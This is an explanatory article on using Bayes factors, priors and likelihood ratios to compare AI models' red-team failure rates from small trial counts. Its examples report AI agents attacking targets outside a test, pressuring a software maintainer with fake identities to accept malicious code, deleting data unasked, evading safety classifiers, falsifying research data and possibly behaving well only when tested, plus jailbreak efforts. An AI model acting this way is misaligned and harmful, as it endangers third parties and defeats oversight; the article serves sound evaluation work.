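# Comparing the failure rates of AI models from a few red-team trials: Bayes factors, priors and fiducial measures

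## Red-team trials, failure rates and the Bayes factor

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave. A tester might try to talk the model into explaining how to build a weapon, or give it a very hard task along with a tempting way to cheat. Developers do this before releasing a model, and outside evaluators do it too. Each independent attempt is a trial, and a scoring rule marks it as a failure if the model misbehaved. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial ends in failure.

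A tester can't observe a model's failure rate p directly, only a count, such as 3 failures in 20 trials, which many values of p could have produced. Comparing two models is harder because both rates are unknown. A company might claim that its new model fails less often than its old one after a handful of trials on each. The Bayes factor is the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly the results favour that claim over a rival claim. It is the probability of the results under the first claim divided by their probability under the second.

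A failure rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the tester samples, as well as on the model, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A tester can therefore change the rate without changing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its September model, gives an example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the testers had apparently left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

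### Why the counts are small

Some trials can be run quickly, while others take a skilled person hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had only three days to test Astra but ran one simulated task 10,000 times. By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak (to get past its safety training and filters). The government's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as from minutes to several hours. As safeguards improve, each trial of this kind therefore takes more expert time, and the same budget covers fewer of them. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six hours of expert work produced one universal jailbreak (an attack that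 works across many forbidden requests). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute then could not properly test whether the final version had fixed it.

Long agent runs, in which a model works on its own over many steps with software tools, are also expensive. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. It was the first model to finish, so the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, must have finished in none of its 10. Several older models had only five runs at full length. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear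 all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. These runs tested ability rather than good behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same if the evaluator scores a completed attack as the bad outcome.

The failures that people worry about most are rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an automated monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags, less than half of Sol's 73. A small test would almost certainly miss this improvement, since twenty tasks drawn at random would contain no flag about 99% of the time for Astra and 97% for Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports even lower figures. In internal use, the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks,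 and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Sometimes the runs are expensive and the failures are serious. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Agents took some unsanctioned action in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs. One was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and by subtraction the other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Is the difference between 9 of 43 and 1 of 35 good evidence that one model is more dangerous than the other under those conditions? AISI warned that it had seen only "a small number of events"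 and could not yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### The developer and the regulator

In questions like that one, the developer wants to show that its new model is safer than the old one, and the regulator has to decide whether the results show it. They may read the same table of counts with different expectations and have different things to lose from a mistake.

OpenAI concluded from its own tests and simulations that Astra is better aligned than Sol. At the end of the same month, AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be correct, because the two organisations used different procedures and so measured different failure rates. A developer and a regulator therefore have to agree on what counts as a trial before they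 can compare failure rates statistically. Suppose they have agreed, and can run 20 trials on each model.

In the 3-and-0 example, the old model fails in 3 of 20 trials and the new model in 0 of 20. This is the result the developer was hoping for. It is close to the result in AISI's network simulation, 3 of 10 and 0 of 10, except that there the newer model did worse.

In the 0-and-0 example, both models fail in 0 of 20 trials. Two models that each fail, on average, once in every fifty trials would produce the same result about 45% of the time, so it does not establish that both are safe. Nor does it establish that they are equally safe. OpenAI gave a similar caution about a test in which Astra made no attacks on a planted target, saying that the result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in the real world.

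### The binomial model and the Beta distribution

The usual model for such counts is the binomial. It assumes that every trial has the same failure probability p and that no trial affects another. (Real agent runs can break the second assumption: in the July incident, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.) Under these assumptions the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

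P(k | n, p) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For the old model's 3 failures in 20, C(20, 3) is 1,140. A failure rate of 15% gives the observed count a probability of 0.243, and no other rate gives it a higher one. But a rate of 5% still gives 0.060 and a rate of 30% gives 0.072, so the data hardly rule these out.

With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has an 82% chance of no failures in 20 trials; at 5% the chance is 36%, and at 15% it is just under 4%. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and might have wrongly reported that Astra does not falsify data.

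A Bayesian analysis adds a prior distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate p that describes what someone believes about p before seeing the data. For a rate between 0 and 1, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is called the uniform prior because it gives every failure rate the same density. Another standard default is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

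The convenience shows when the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data at each value of p. Both are powers of p times powers of (1 − p), so the exponents simply add up, and after k failures in n trials

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The result is the posterior distribution, the updated belief about the rate. The values a and b act like failures and non-failures already counted. Starting from the uniform prior, the old model in the 3-and-0 example ends at Beta(4, 18), with a mean failure rate of 18%, and the new model at Beta(1, 21), with a mean of 4.5%. The new model's mean is above zero even though it never failed, because twenty trials without a failure don't show that its failure rate is zero. Under Beta(1, 21), there is still a 5% probability that it fails more than 13% of the time.

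### From the likelihood ratio to the Bayes factor

Posterior distributions describe each failure rate, but the developer and the regulator want a measure of how far the data support one hypothesis over another.

The calculation is simplest when both hypotheses are exact failure rates. The probability of the new model's 20 clean trials is 0.358 if its failure rate is 5% and 0.0388 if it is 15%. The data are therefore about 9.2 times as probable at the 5% rate, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Calculating it requires no prior distribution. A ratio close to 1 means that the data barely distinguish the hypotheses. For example, Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts with no failures and finds that it favours a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3.

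Most claims that matter do not name exact rates, though. "The new model fails less often than the old one" is true of endlessly many pairs of rates, and each pair gives the data a different probability. To get one probability for the whole hypothesis, the analyst averages over the rates that it allows, and weights them by a prior distribution. The Bayes factor is the ratio that results when at least one of the two hypotheses needs this averaging:

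Bayes factor = (average probability of the data under hypothesis 1) / (average probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

The smallest example again uses the new model's 20 clean trials. Hypothesis 1 gives the failure rate a uniform prior, and hypothesis 2 fixes it at 15%. Under hypothesis 1, the probability of 20 clean trials is the average of (1 − p)^20 over all rates p from 0 to 1, which is 1/21, or 0.0476. Under hypothesis 2, it is 0.0388, so the Bayes factor is about 1.2, far below the earlier 9.2. It is lower because the average under the uniform prior includes all rates between 0 and 1, and most of them are so high that 20 clean trials would be very unlikely.

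With two models, the analyst averages over two rates. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) describes the version medical researchers use to test whether two treatments differ. Under one hypothesis, both treatments have the same rate, and the analyst averages over a prior for that rate. Under the other, each treatment has its own rate, and the analyst needs a joint prior for the pair. For a directional claim such as the developer's, the joint prior covers only pairs in which the new model's rate is lower.

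Dablander and colleagues also give the common verbal scale. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. If it is below 1, the data favour the other hypothesis, and its reciprocal gives the strength of that evidence on the same scale. They add that the Bayes factor is a continuous measure. Values of 9.9 and 10.1 are nearly equal evidence, even though they fall in different categories.

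### Prior odds and prior distributions

A Bayes factor does not tell anyone how probable a hypothesis is. For that one needs the prior odds, which express how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other before the data. The rule connecting them is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose that the trials yield a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of the new model being safer. A developer who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that claim ends at 40 to 1. A regulator who began at 4 to 1 against it ends at 2.5 to 1 in favour. Their final odds still differ, but they can agree that the trials multiplied everyone's odds by ten, and a report can publish that factor without endorsing anyone's prior odds. This is much of the appeal of Bayes factors when the parties do not trust each other's priors.

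The Bayes factor still depends on prior assumptions, even though the prior odds, which compare one whole hypothesis with the other, drop out. As Dablander and colleagues stress, it depends crucially on the prior distribution, which spreads belief over the failure rates within a hypothesis. That distribution supplies the weights for averaging the likelihood over those rates.

The developer and the regulator can agree on even prior odds for the hypothesis of a 15% failure rate and still get different Bayes factors from the 20 clean trials. One of them gives the open hypothesis a uniform prior and gets a Bayes factor of 1.2 against the 15% hypothesis, which is weak evidence on the verbal scale. The other has seen many models and expects failure rates of around 1%, so uses a Beta(1, 99) prior and gets 21, which is strong evidence.

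## Comparing two exact failure rates without a prior distribution

The developer and the regulator got 1.2 and 21 from the same 20 clean trials because they used different prior distributions. If each hypothesis is an exact failure rate, that source of disagreement disappears. But someone still has to choose the two rates, and that choice can change the answer even more than the prior did.

### The ratio for zero failures and for one failure

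Call the higher rate p1 and the lower rate p0. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p1)^n at the first rate and (1 − p0)^n at the second, so

likelihood ratio for 0 failures = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n.

The fraction in brackets is below 1, so every further clean trial pushes the ratio down, towards the lower rate.

If one trial fails, its factor is p1/p0 instead. The number of ways to choose which trial failed is the same under both hypotheses and cancels, which leaves

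likelihood ratio for 1 failure = (p1/p0) · [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − 1).

Each further failure replaces one pass's factor in the likelihood ratio, (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), with p1/p0. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether an AI agent has got worse, uses this likelihood ratio to compare pass rates of 90% and 80%, which are failure rates of 10% and 20%. Each failure doubles the ratio and each pass multiplies it by 8/9, so about six passes cancel one failure.

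### Rare failures and large samples

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, supplied the example in which a clean test of 520 prompts favoured a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The public benchmark AdvBench has the same number of prompts, and one rate is half the other because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The probability of a clean result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate, is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. For a single failure, the ratio is 1.54. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would be 56% confident in the lower one after a clean result, and 61% confident in the higher one after a single failure.

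Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds when the testing budget is fixed. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence for safety is zero failures. The ceiling on evidence for safety is therefore the likelihood ratio for zero failures in the largest number of trials the budget allows, and rescoring the same results cannot raise it.

When both rates are small, the zero-failure ratio is close to e^(−n(p1 − p0)), where n(p1 − p0) is the difference between the numbers of failures the two hypotheses predict. A test with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of ten when the higher rate predicts about 2.3 more failures than the lower one. If the lower rate is half the higher one, dividing both by ten makes the required test ten times longer. The table shows this for four rates. The last column gives Kaur's sample sizes, and the middle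 columns convert Kaur's results for 520 prompts from bits into factors.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | 0 failures in 520 | 1 failure in 520 | Clean trials for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.30 for the lower rate | 1.54 for the higher rate | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.95 for the higher rate | 46,049 |
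| 0.001% | 1.003 for the lower rate | 1.99 for the higher rate | 460,514 |

A clean run of AdvBench is therefore good evidence for 0.5% over 1%, but almost no evidence for 0.005% over 0.01%. When one rate is twice the other, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot favour the lower rate by a factor of 10 if the higher rate is below about 0.0046%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures, but that for the rarest ones the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

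These sample sizes assume independent trials, so they are too optimistic when prompts are related. They could also be too pessimistic, because Kaur says the limit would move if someone found a way of eliciting rare failures with effort that grew more slowly than 1/p. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) may describe one. Its method uses the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities to make failures more common, then measures the raised failure rate and extrapolates back to the original one. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, it estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

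That would be enough to tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. It helps less with Kaur's comparison, where the rates differ by only a factor of two, because an estimate can be off by more than that. Of the 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which an outside regulator may not have.

### When one failure favours the lower rate

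In the first row of the table, one failure in 520 trials favours the lower rate of 0.5% over the higher rate of 1% by a factor of 6.8. On average, 520 trials would produce 2.6 failures at the lower rate and 5.2 at the higher, and one failure is closer to 2.6. The failure itself favours the higher rate by a factor of 2, but the 519 clean trials favour the lower rate by a factor of almost 14.

One failure in 520 trials is no evidence either way between a failure rate of about 0.27% and half that rate, because the two effects cancel. With 20 trials, they cancel when the higher rate is about 6.9%. Since 10% is above this, a developer whose model fails once in 20 trials can correctly say that the result favours 5% over 10%, though only by a factor of 1.4.

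Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the crossing occurs where the higher rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials. A clean result then favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.4, and a single failure favours the higher rate by the same factor. Below the crossing rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. As the rates shrink, the factor for a single failure approaches 2, the ratio of the two rates, while the factor for a clean result approaches 1.

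Above the crossing rate, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For 520 trials, the two results favour different rates, with the clean result stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur describes the clean result as outweighing the failure anywhere above the crossing rate. Kaur's example is a rate of 1%, where the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. But at 1% both results favour the lower rate, so there is no opposing evidence to outweigh.

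All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, but trials without a failure are almost no evidence that it can't.

### Attacks that work on every model

The ratio depends on how differently a test turns out for safe and unsafe models. Kaur makes this point by replacing p1 and p0 with the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. Suppose a skilled red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, which favours safety by a factor of 9. A fixed set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to match it. (The whole campaign counts as one trial here, however many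 prompts the team tries.)

Now suppose that the team also breaks 90% of safe models. The ratio is then 1 whether the attack succeeds or fails, so even repeated attacks provide no evidence either way. If the team breaks 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together favour safety by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the first team got from one failed campaign. An attack success rate published on its own is therefore not enough to show how strong the evidence from a result is.

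AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the fact that its experts broke a new model hardly distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones. The effort they needed is more informative, as it differed 40-fold between two models. A test can also distinguish models by limiting that effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI describes attacking four models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

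The two probabilities are hard to estimate, and Kaur's 90% and 10% are only illustrations. To estimate the first, a tester needs a reference model that is known to be unsafe, and has to assume that the new model would respond to the attack in a similar way if it were unsafe too. A model that recognises the test and behaves well during it would violate that assumption. The second is even harder to estimate because it requires a reference model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

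### Twenty clean trials

The new model in the 3-and-0 example had no failures in 20 trials. For rates of 10% and 1%, the likelihood ratio is (0.90/0.99)^20, or 0.149, so the result favours 1% by a factor of 6.7. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^20, or 0.904, so the result favours 0.5% by a factor of only 1.1.

The statistician Richard Royall proposed calling a likelihood ratio above 8 fairly strong evidence and one above 32 strong, according to *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009). The ratio of 6.7 is slightly below the first threshold, and two more clean trials would raise it above 8. The comparison that gave a ratio of 1.1 would need 413 clean trials in total to reach 8.

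Choosing an even lower rival rate hardly strengthens the evidence. A clean trial counts most against a failure rate p when the rival rate is zero, and it then favours the rival by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Twenty clean trials can therefore count against a 10% rate by a factor of at most about 8.2, and against a 1% rate by at most about 1.22. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the logarithm of 1/(1 − p) to work out how many clean results a tester needs to certify an AI agent.

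Raising the higher rate has a much larger effect. The same 20 trials favour 1% over 30% by a factor of about 1,000. A developer could truthfully publish that number, but the regulator would learn very little from it if nobody had thought the failure rate was near 30%.

The trials also favour 10% over 30%, by a factor of 152, even though 10% explains them poorly compared with 1%. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critical blog post, objects to likelihood ratios because learning that one hypothesis does worse than another gives no evidence for or against either alone. Royall accepted this premise and held that data are evidence only about one hypothesis relative to another. This is a limitation for a regulator, because the trials can favour one failure rate over a worse one even when the model is too dangerous to release.

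With two models, the choice of rates can even reverse the answer. Suppose the developer claims that the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 1%. We can compare this claim with two versions of "the models are equally safe": both fail 10% of the time, or both fail 1% of the time. In the 0-and-0 example, the data favour the claim over the first version by a factor of 6.7, but they favour the second version over the claim by the same factor. In the 3-and-0 example, the data favour the claim over both versions, by a factor of 6.7 for the first and about 198 for the second.

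### Why a developer and a regulator would name different rates

Manufacturers and their customers have a similar problem when they inspect a sample of goods to decide whether to accept a whole shipment. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes two defect rates. The producer wants a shipment to pass if its defect rate is no higher than an agreed baseline, called the acceptable quality level. The customer sets a higher rate at which shipments should almost always be rejected.

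A developer is in the producer's position and will naturally think about the failure rate it expects its model to achieve. If it expects 1%, and the old model failed about 10% of the time, comparing 10% with 1% is reasonable. A developer that has to meet a fixed requirement might compare rates that are closer together. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems for safety-related uses, considers a system whose expected failure rate is about half the required one.

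The regulator has to consider everyone who will use the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. At a rate of 1%, a billion runs would produce about ten million. If the failures are serious, the regulator will treat 1% as unacceptable and ask whether the true rate is lower, perhaps 0.5%. From the same 20 clean trials, the developer reports a factor of 6.7 and the regulator reports 1.1. Both calculations are correct, and neither uses a prior distribution. The factors differ because the developer treats 1% as the safe rate, while the regulator treats it as the dangerous one.

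Under the US military's sampling standard, the producer and the customer are supposed to agree on the acceptable quality level first, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains. A developer and a regulator could likewise agree on both failure rates first. But the regulator may only want to know whether the model fails less than 1% of the time. That hypothesis covers every rate from 0 to 1%, so the regulator needs a prior distribution to calculate a Bayes factor for it.

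## How the prior on failure rates changes the Bayes factor

When the regulator asks whether the new model fails less than 1% of the time, the Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. The 20 clean trials favour "below 1%" over "above 1%" by a factor of 23 under a uniform prior, but only 1.4 under a Beta(1, 99) prior. Each factor is the odds of "below 1%" after the trials divided by the odds before them: 0.235/0.0101 for the uniform prior and 2.31/1.70 for Beta(1, 99). The factors differ because the two priors weight the rates above 1% differently. Under the uniform prior, the average rate above 1% is about 50%, and 20 clean trials are very strong evidence against a rate that high. Under Beta(1, 99), the average rate above 1% is about 2%, and a model with that rate passes 20 trials in a row two times out of three.

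The developer and the regulator can ask whether the two models' unknown failure rates are equal or different, or whether the new model's rate is lower or higher than the old one's. People easily confuse these questions, but changing the prior can greatly change the answer to the first while barely changing the answer to the second.

### Equal rates or different rates

Suppose each model gets n trials, and the old model fails k times and the new one m times. Under the "equal rates" hypothesis, both models share a single unknown failure rate, which has a Beta(a, b) prior. Under the "different rates" hypothesis, each model has its own rate, and the two rates have independent Beta(a, b) priors.

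The calculation needs the average probability of k failures in n trials when the rate has a Beta(a, b) prior, which is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b).

Here B is the beta function, and for whole numbers B(x, y) equals (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!. Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial distribution, and *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) uses it for a similar problem. Under "different rates", the probability of both counts is the product of two such terms. Under "equal rates", the analyst can pool the trials into k + m failures out of 2n. The numbers of arrangements are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

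The Bayes factor for equal rates is B(a, b) · B(a + k + m, b + 2n − k − m) / [B(a + k, b + n − k) · B(a + m, b + n − m)].

Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayes factor tests in the 1930s, published the uniform-prior version of this formula in 1935 (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021, *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*).

For the 0-and-0 example with a Beta(1, b) prior, every term has the form B(1, y), which is 1/y. The formula then shrinks to

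Bayes factor for equal rates = (b + n)² / (b(b + 2n)).

With 20 trials per model, the uniform prior (b = 1) gives a Bayes factor of 21²/41, or 10.8, which is strong evidence for equality on the usual verbal scale. The Beta(1, 99) prior gives 119²/(99 × 139), or 1.03, which is practically no evidence.

The 10.8 can be derived by treating the old model's 20 clean trials as coming first. Under "different rates", these trials carry no information about the new model. With a uniform prior, every failure count from 0 to 20 is equally probable for the new model, so the probability that its 20 trials are also clean is 1/21. Under "equal rates", the old model's clean trials have already made a low common rate probable, and that probability is 21/41. The ratio of 21/41 to 1/21 is 10.8.

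"Different rates" does badly here because, with a uniform prior, it predicts many failures that did not occur. It gives a 48% probability that the new model fails in 11 or more of its 20 trials. Hardly anyone believes that about a model that a company is about to release, so "equal rates" gains little support from predicting the data better. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, "different rates" gives the second clean run a probability of 83% and "equal rates" gives it 86%, so the run only slightly favors "equal rates".

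The formula is equivalent to 1 + n²/(b(b + 2n)), which is always above 1. Two clean runs therefore favour equality for every value of b, and b only determines how strongly. For a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of equality, a tester needs 19 clean trials per model under the uniform prior but 1,831 under Beta(1, 99).

### Three failures against none

In the 3-and-0 example, the prior changes which hypothesis the data favour. We can again take the results in sequence. Given that the old model failed in 3 of 20 trials, we calculate the probability under each hypothesis that the new model has no failures. The Bayes factor for different rates is the probability under different rates divided by the probability under equal rates.

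| Prior for each rate | Clean run if rates differ | Clean run if rates are equal | Bayes factor for different rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 4.8% | 5.9% | 0.81 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 12.5% | 7.9% | 1.6 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 31% | 11% | 2.8 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 83% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 69% | 11% | 6.5 |

Under the uniform prior, a clean run by the new model is unlikely if the two failure rates are equal, because the old model failed three times. It is slightly less likely if the rates differ, because the new model's rate is then drawn from anywhere between 0 and 1 and is usually high. The data therefore favour equality by a factor of 1/0.81, or about 1.2. Under every other prior in the table, they favour a difference.

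As the prior moves towards low failure rates, the Bayes factor rises and then falls. Among the Beta(1, b) priors it peaks at 2.8, near b = 12. Under Beta(1, 99), failures are rare under both hypotheses. If the two models share a single rate, that rate is probably still low enough, even after the old model's three failures, for the new model to pass 20 trials without failing, so the old model's failures look like bad luck.

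Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.1, 0.9) both have a mean of 10%, but the first gives a Bayes factor of 2.8 and the second gives 6.5. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), a model's failure rate has about a 62% probability of being below 1%, and the remaining probability is spread between 1% and 100%. Two models with independent rates will therefore often differ widely, so a result like 3 failures for one model and 0 for the other is unsurprising.

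Dablander and colleagues advise against symmetric Beta priors with parameters below 1, such as the Jeffreys prior, because the density is undefined at rates of exactly 0 and 1. The same objection applies equally to Beta(0.1, 0.9). *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) tested Beta priors with tiny first parameters for estimating rare events and found that their 95% intervals performed very poorly over a wide range of small rates, even when the prior's mean equalled the true rate. However, Beta(0.1, 0.9) roughly matches the belief that a safeguard either works almost perfectly or has a serious hole in it.

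The prior for the common rate is also a choice. The table uses the same Beta(a, b) for it as for the separate rates, which is convenient but not required. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, argue that the prior under "different rates" already implies a prior for the common rate, and that using any other is a contradiction. The implied prior is the joint prior of the two rates, conditioned on their difference being zero. For two uniform priors, it is also uniform. For two Beta(1, 99) priors, it is Beta(1, 197), which has a mean of about 0.5%, and a common rate that low makes three failures much less likely. This change alone raises the Beta(1, 99) Bayes factor for different rates from 1.6 to 6.7.

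### Which model fails less often

The developer claimed that the new model fails less often, not merely that the rates differ. To test this claim, we can assume that the rates differ and compare "new rate lower" with "new rate higher". If the rates have independent, identical priors, these hypotheses start with even odds, so the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds.

Under the uniform prior, the old model's rate ends at Beta(4, 18) and the new one's at Beta(1, 21). The probability that the new rate is higher is

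(21 · 20 · 19 · 18) / (42 · 41 · 40 · 39) = 0.0535.

The Bayes factor for "lower" is 0.9465/0.0535, or 17.7. Under Beta(1, 99), the probability against "lower" is (119 · 118 · 117 · 116)/(238 · 237 · 236 · 235), or 0.0609, and the Bayes factor is 15.4. Both probabilities are near 1/16 because each is a product of four fractions close to one half. The Bayes factor never falls below 15 under a Beta(1, b) prior, however large b becomes.

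The question of which model has the higher failure rate is less sensitive to the prior, because both hypotheses have two unknown rates. The hypotheses are the two halves of one joint distribution, so a prior that spreads probability over implausibly high rates lowers the average probability of the data in both. When we compare "different" with "equal", the same spreading lowers the average probability of the data twice under "different", once for each rate, but only once under "equal". In the 0-and-0 example, the Bayes factor for direction is exactly 1 under every prior that treats the models alike, which is surely the right answer.

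Some priors still change the Bayes factor a lot. For the 3-and-0 example, it is 34 under the Jeffreys prior and about 170 under Beta(0.1, 0.9). With a Beta(a, b) prior, the first parameter of the new model's posterior is still a after 20 trials without a failure. A small a therefore leaves most of the probability very close to zero, and the old model's rate is almost certainly higher than that.

A prior that ties the two rates together pushes the Bayes factor the other way. For any two different rates, the 3-and-0 result is more likely if the new model has the lower rate than if the rates are swapped. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the cube of the odds ratio, where the odds of a rate p are p/(1 − p). Suppose the new model is a light revision of the old one, and everyone agrees that their odds of failing differ by a factor of at most 1.5. If the prior treats the models alike, the Bayes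 factor then cannot exceed 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is far below 17.7. Dablander and colleagues cite a 1998 article in which J. Howard recommends dependent priors for this question because independent ones are not "sufficiently cautious". Successive models from one company usually have a lot in common, so the advice applies here.

Under the uniform prior, the same 40 trials favour equality over difference by a factor of 1.2 and "lower" over "higher" by a factor of 17.7. These results are consistent, because someone can be nearly certain which way a difference would go if there is one and still doubt that there is one. Wagenmakers and Ly show this with three constructed data sets of 20, 82 and 332 observations, each of which favours a positive effect over a negative one by a factor of 48. The smallest favours some effect over none by a factor of 2, the middle one is neutral, and the largest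 favours no effect by a factor of 2.

A developer who publishes only the 17.7 has therefore assumed away the possibility that the new model is no better. Comparing "lower" with "equal" is more demanding. The Bayes factor for this comparison is the factor for different rates multiplied by twice the posterior probability of "lower". For the 3-and-0 result, it is 1.5 under the uniform prior, 2.9 under Beta(1, 99), 5.2 under Beta(1, 9) and 12.9 under Beta(0.1, 0.9). These values range from weak to strong on the verbal scale.

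### Two standard tests that disagree

Medical statisticians have run into the same problem with far larger samples. Dablander and colleagues compared two standard Bayes factor tests for whether two proportions are equal. The more popular test gives the proportions independent Beta priors, uniform by default, as in the calculations above. The other takes the log odds of each proportion, log(p/(1 − p)), and puts standard normal priors on their average and their difference.

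The team applied both tests to 39 results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that had been reported as showing no significant difference. The median Bayes factor in favour of equality was 12.30 with independent priors and 4.79 with the log-odds test. The gap was widest when both proportions were very low or very high. In several comparisons of two HPV vaccines, the test with independent priors gave Bayes factors of about 100 in favour of equality, while the log-odds test never gave one above 10.

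For 0 events in 100 patients in each group, the two tests give Bayes factors of 50.75 and 1.40. (The 50.75 comes from the formula in the 0-and-0 example, with b = 1 and n = 100.) For 50 events in each group of 100, the factors are much closer, at 5.70 and 3.67. Red-team results on a well-defended model look much more like 0 in 100 than 50 in 100.

The tests can favour opposite hypotheses. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on the placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. The independent test favours equality by a factor of about 20, while the log-odds test favours a difference by a factor of 5.36.

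With independent uniform priors, learning that one group's failure rate is close to zero leaves the other group's expected rate at 50%. The "different" hypothesis therefore predicts a large gap, and it fits the data badly when both rates turn out to be tiny. Under the log-odds prior, a low rate in one group makes a low rate in the other more probable, and the expected gap shrinks as the rates approach zero. "Different" then makes nearly the same predictions as "equal", so the data cannot favour either by much.

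Dablander and colleagues tested whether the dependence between the two rates was responsible by building a prior with strong dependence but no log-odds scale. The evidence for equality was still strongest at extreme rates, so they concluded that the log-odds scale makes the difference. On that scale, 5% and 10% are much further apart than 50% and 55%, so a prior that makes large log-odds differences improbable also makes large gaps between low rates improbable.

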